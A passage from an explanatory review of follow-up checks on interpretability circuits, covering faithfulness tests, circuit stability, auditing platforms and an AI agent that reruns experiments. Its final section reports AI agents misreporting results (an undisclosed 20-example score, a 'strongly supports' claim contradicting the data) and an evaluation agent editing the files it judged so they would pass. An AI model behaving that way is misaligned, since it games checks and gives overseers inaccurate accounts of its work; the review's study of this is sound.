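- **Independence:** if the circuit contains everything relevant, then after its removal the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit. The threshold is 90% of such random connections.

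The last column reports an easier test, which asks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits of a given size.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beats random circuits of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30% of the network |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Disputed | 30% of the network |
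| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the network |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the network |

The paper reports in its main results that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but reports in its appendix that the circuit failed.

Of the four circuits from trained networks, the name circuit came closest to equivalence with the full network. It did better than the network on 24% of prompts, compared with 3–10% for the others. Removing about a fifth of its connections caused little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the minimality result Wang and colleagues reported, because they tested whole heads rather than individual connections, and a head can matter even if some of its connections do not.

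Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one. The induction circuit's dataset had only 40 sequences, so the circuit may have passed the independence test partly because the sample was small.

The strict tests refute the idea that the name circuit performs the whole task and contains nothing superfluous. Wang and colleagues had claimed only that it does "the bulk of this task". The easier tests support that claim, since random circuits nine-tenths the size of the network were less faithful. Removing the circuit also did more harm than removing a random one of equal size. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because under the ablation Shi and colleagues used, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the entire network. They conclude that this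 kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

### Searching for the circuit automatically

Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work, so researchers have written programs that score every connection and keep the best. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much the result changes when the data change slightly. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index,

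*J* = (connections in both) / (connections in either).

Méloux and colleagues repeatedly redrew the prompts for the name task in GPT-2 small from the same dataset, with repeats allowed, and found that the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.67. Two circuits of 20 connections each have that overlap if they share 16 of the 24 distinct connections between them. The average rose to 0.88 with newly generated datasets and 0.89 with paraphrased prompts. Redrawing probably does worse because each draw leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and so contains less information. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redraws, and this circuit falls short of that.

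Changing the program's settings had a larger effect. One setting produced a circuit of 20 connections that gave a different answer from the network on 11% of prompts. Another produced a circuit of five connections that differed on 10%, and the two circuits had only one connection in common. As in the XOR study, very different explanations fitted the network about equally well, though here some of the difference between the circuits may come from noise that more data would remove.

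Results were worse for larger models. For the same task in Llama 3.2 1B, the average overlap on redrawn prompts was 0.39, and the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts. But high overlap doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Overlap was 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, almost certainly because the circuit was a single connection.

These results weaken any claim to have found "the" circuit from one run on one dataset, though they don't test the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Part of the instability may come from the network itself, because even when the team measured each connection's effect exactly instead of using the usual approximation, the effect varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

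### Keeping track of later checks

All these teams could work on the same network that Wang and colleagues had studied. Readers of psychoanalytic case reports could seldom re-examine a case, because they had only the remarks the analyst chose to report (the teams do not make this comparison themselves). Access to the same material does not guarantee agreement, since the analysts in Seitz's group all studied the same filmed interview and still disagreed about it. But researchers who disagree about an attention head can run another experiment on it.

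Readers of newer papers may not learn about the later experiments. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the name movers as the heads responsible for the right answer and the S-inhibition heads as the ones that suppress the wrong one, much as the 2022 paper did. This is a reasonable short summary, but a newcomer would not learn from it that the account depends on the ablation used or that it fails when both names repeat.

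In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform for such follow-up work, including failed replications and corrections too small for a paper. Much of this material is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be false.

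Lan and colleagues' main example concerns small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 published conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. Both papers passed peer review without the conflict being caught. Ordinary research resolved it within about two years, when a third team brought the two accounts into a single framework in 2025. According to Lan and colleagues, both explanations were partly right, but differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues report no measurements of whether their platform would have resolved the conflict faster. They acknowledge that the platform depends on people using it, and that researchers currently get little credit for checking one another's work.

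### Running the code

Reviewers usually judge a paper by reading it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that also runs the code, repeats the experiments and tries the findings on new models or data. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. People had written ten of these, and AI agents had produced the other 20. Ten of the AI projects replicated published work and ten answered open questions.

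More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. Most of the projects were machine-made and a single fault was enough to count, so these are not failure rates for published papers. Many faults were minor, such as a missing software package, but others affected the evidence. One human-written project lacked the code for two of its reported experiments. In an AI-written project, the agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full data.

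In one replication, of the name circuit, the AI agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the network's lead, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent nevertheless reported that the result "strongly supports" the published explanation. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the conclusion from its training data. That is plausible, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 fluently describes the circuit's main groups of heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI system's agreement with the literature on a famous circuit is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks the numbers.

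Human judges using the same checklists found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The evaluation agent found 67 of them and reported 51 more. It agreed with the judges on over 80% of items, but versions that could not run the code agreed on only about 45%. The judges took 2.2 hours per project on average. The agent usually took less than half an hour on the AI-written projects and about an hour on the human-written ones.

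Only one person judged each project, and all three judges had co-written the paper, so the comparison needs repeating with outside judges. In early runs, the evaluation agent sometimes edited the files it was judging so that they would pass, and Bai and colleagues restricted its access to them.
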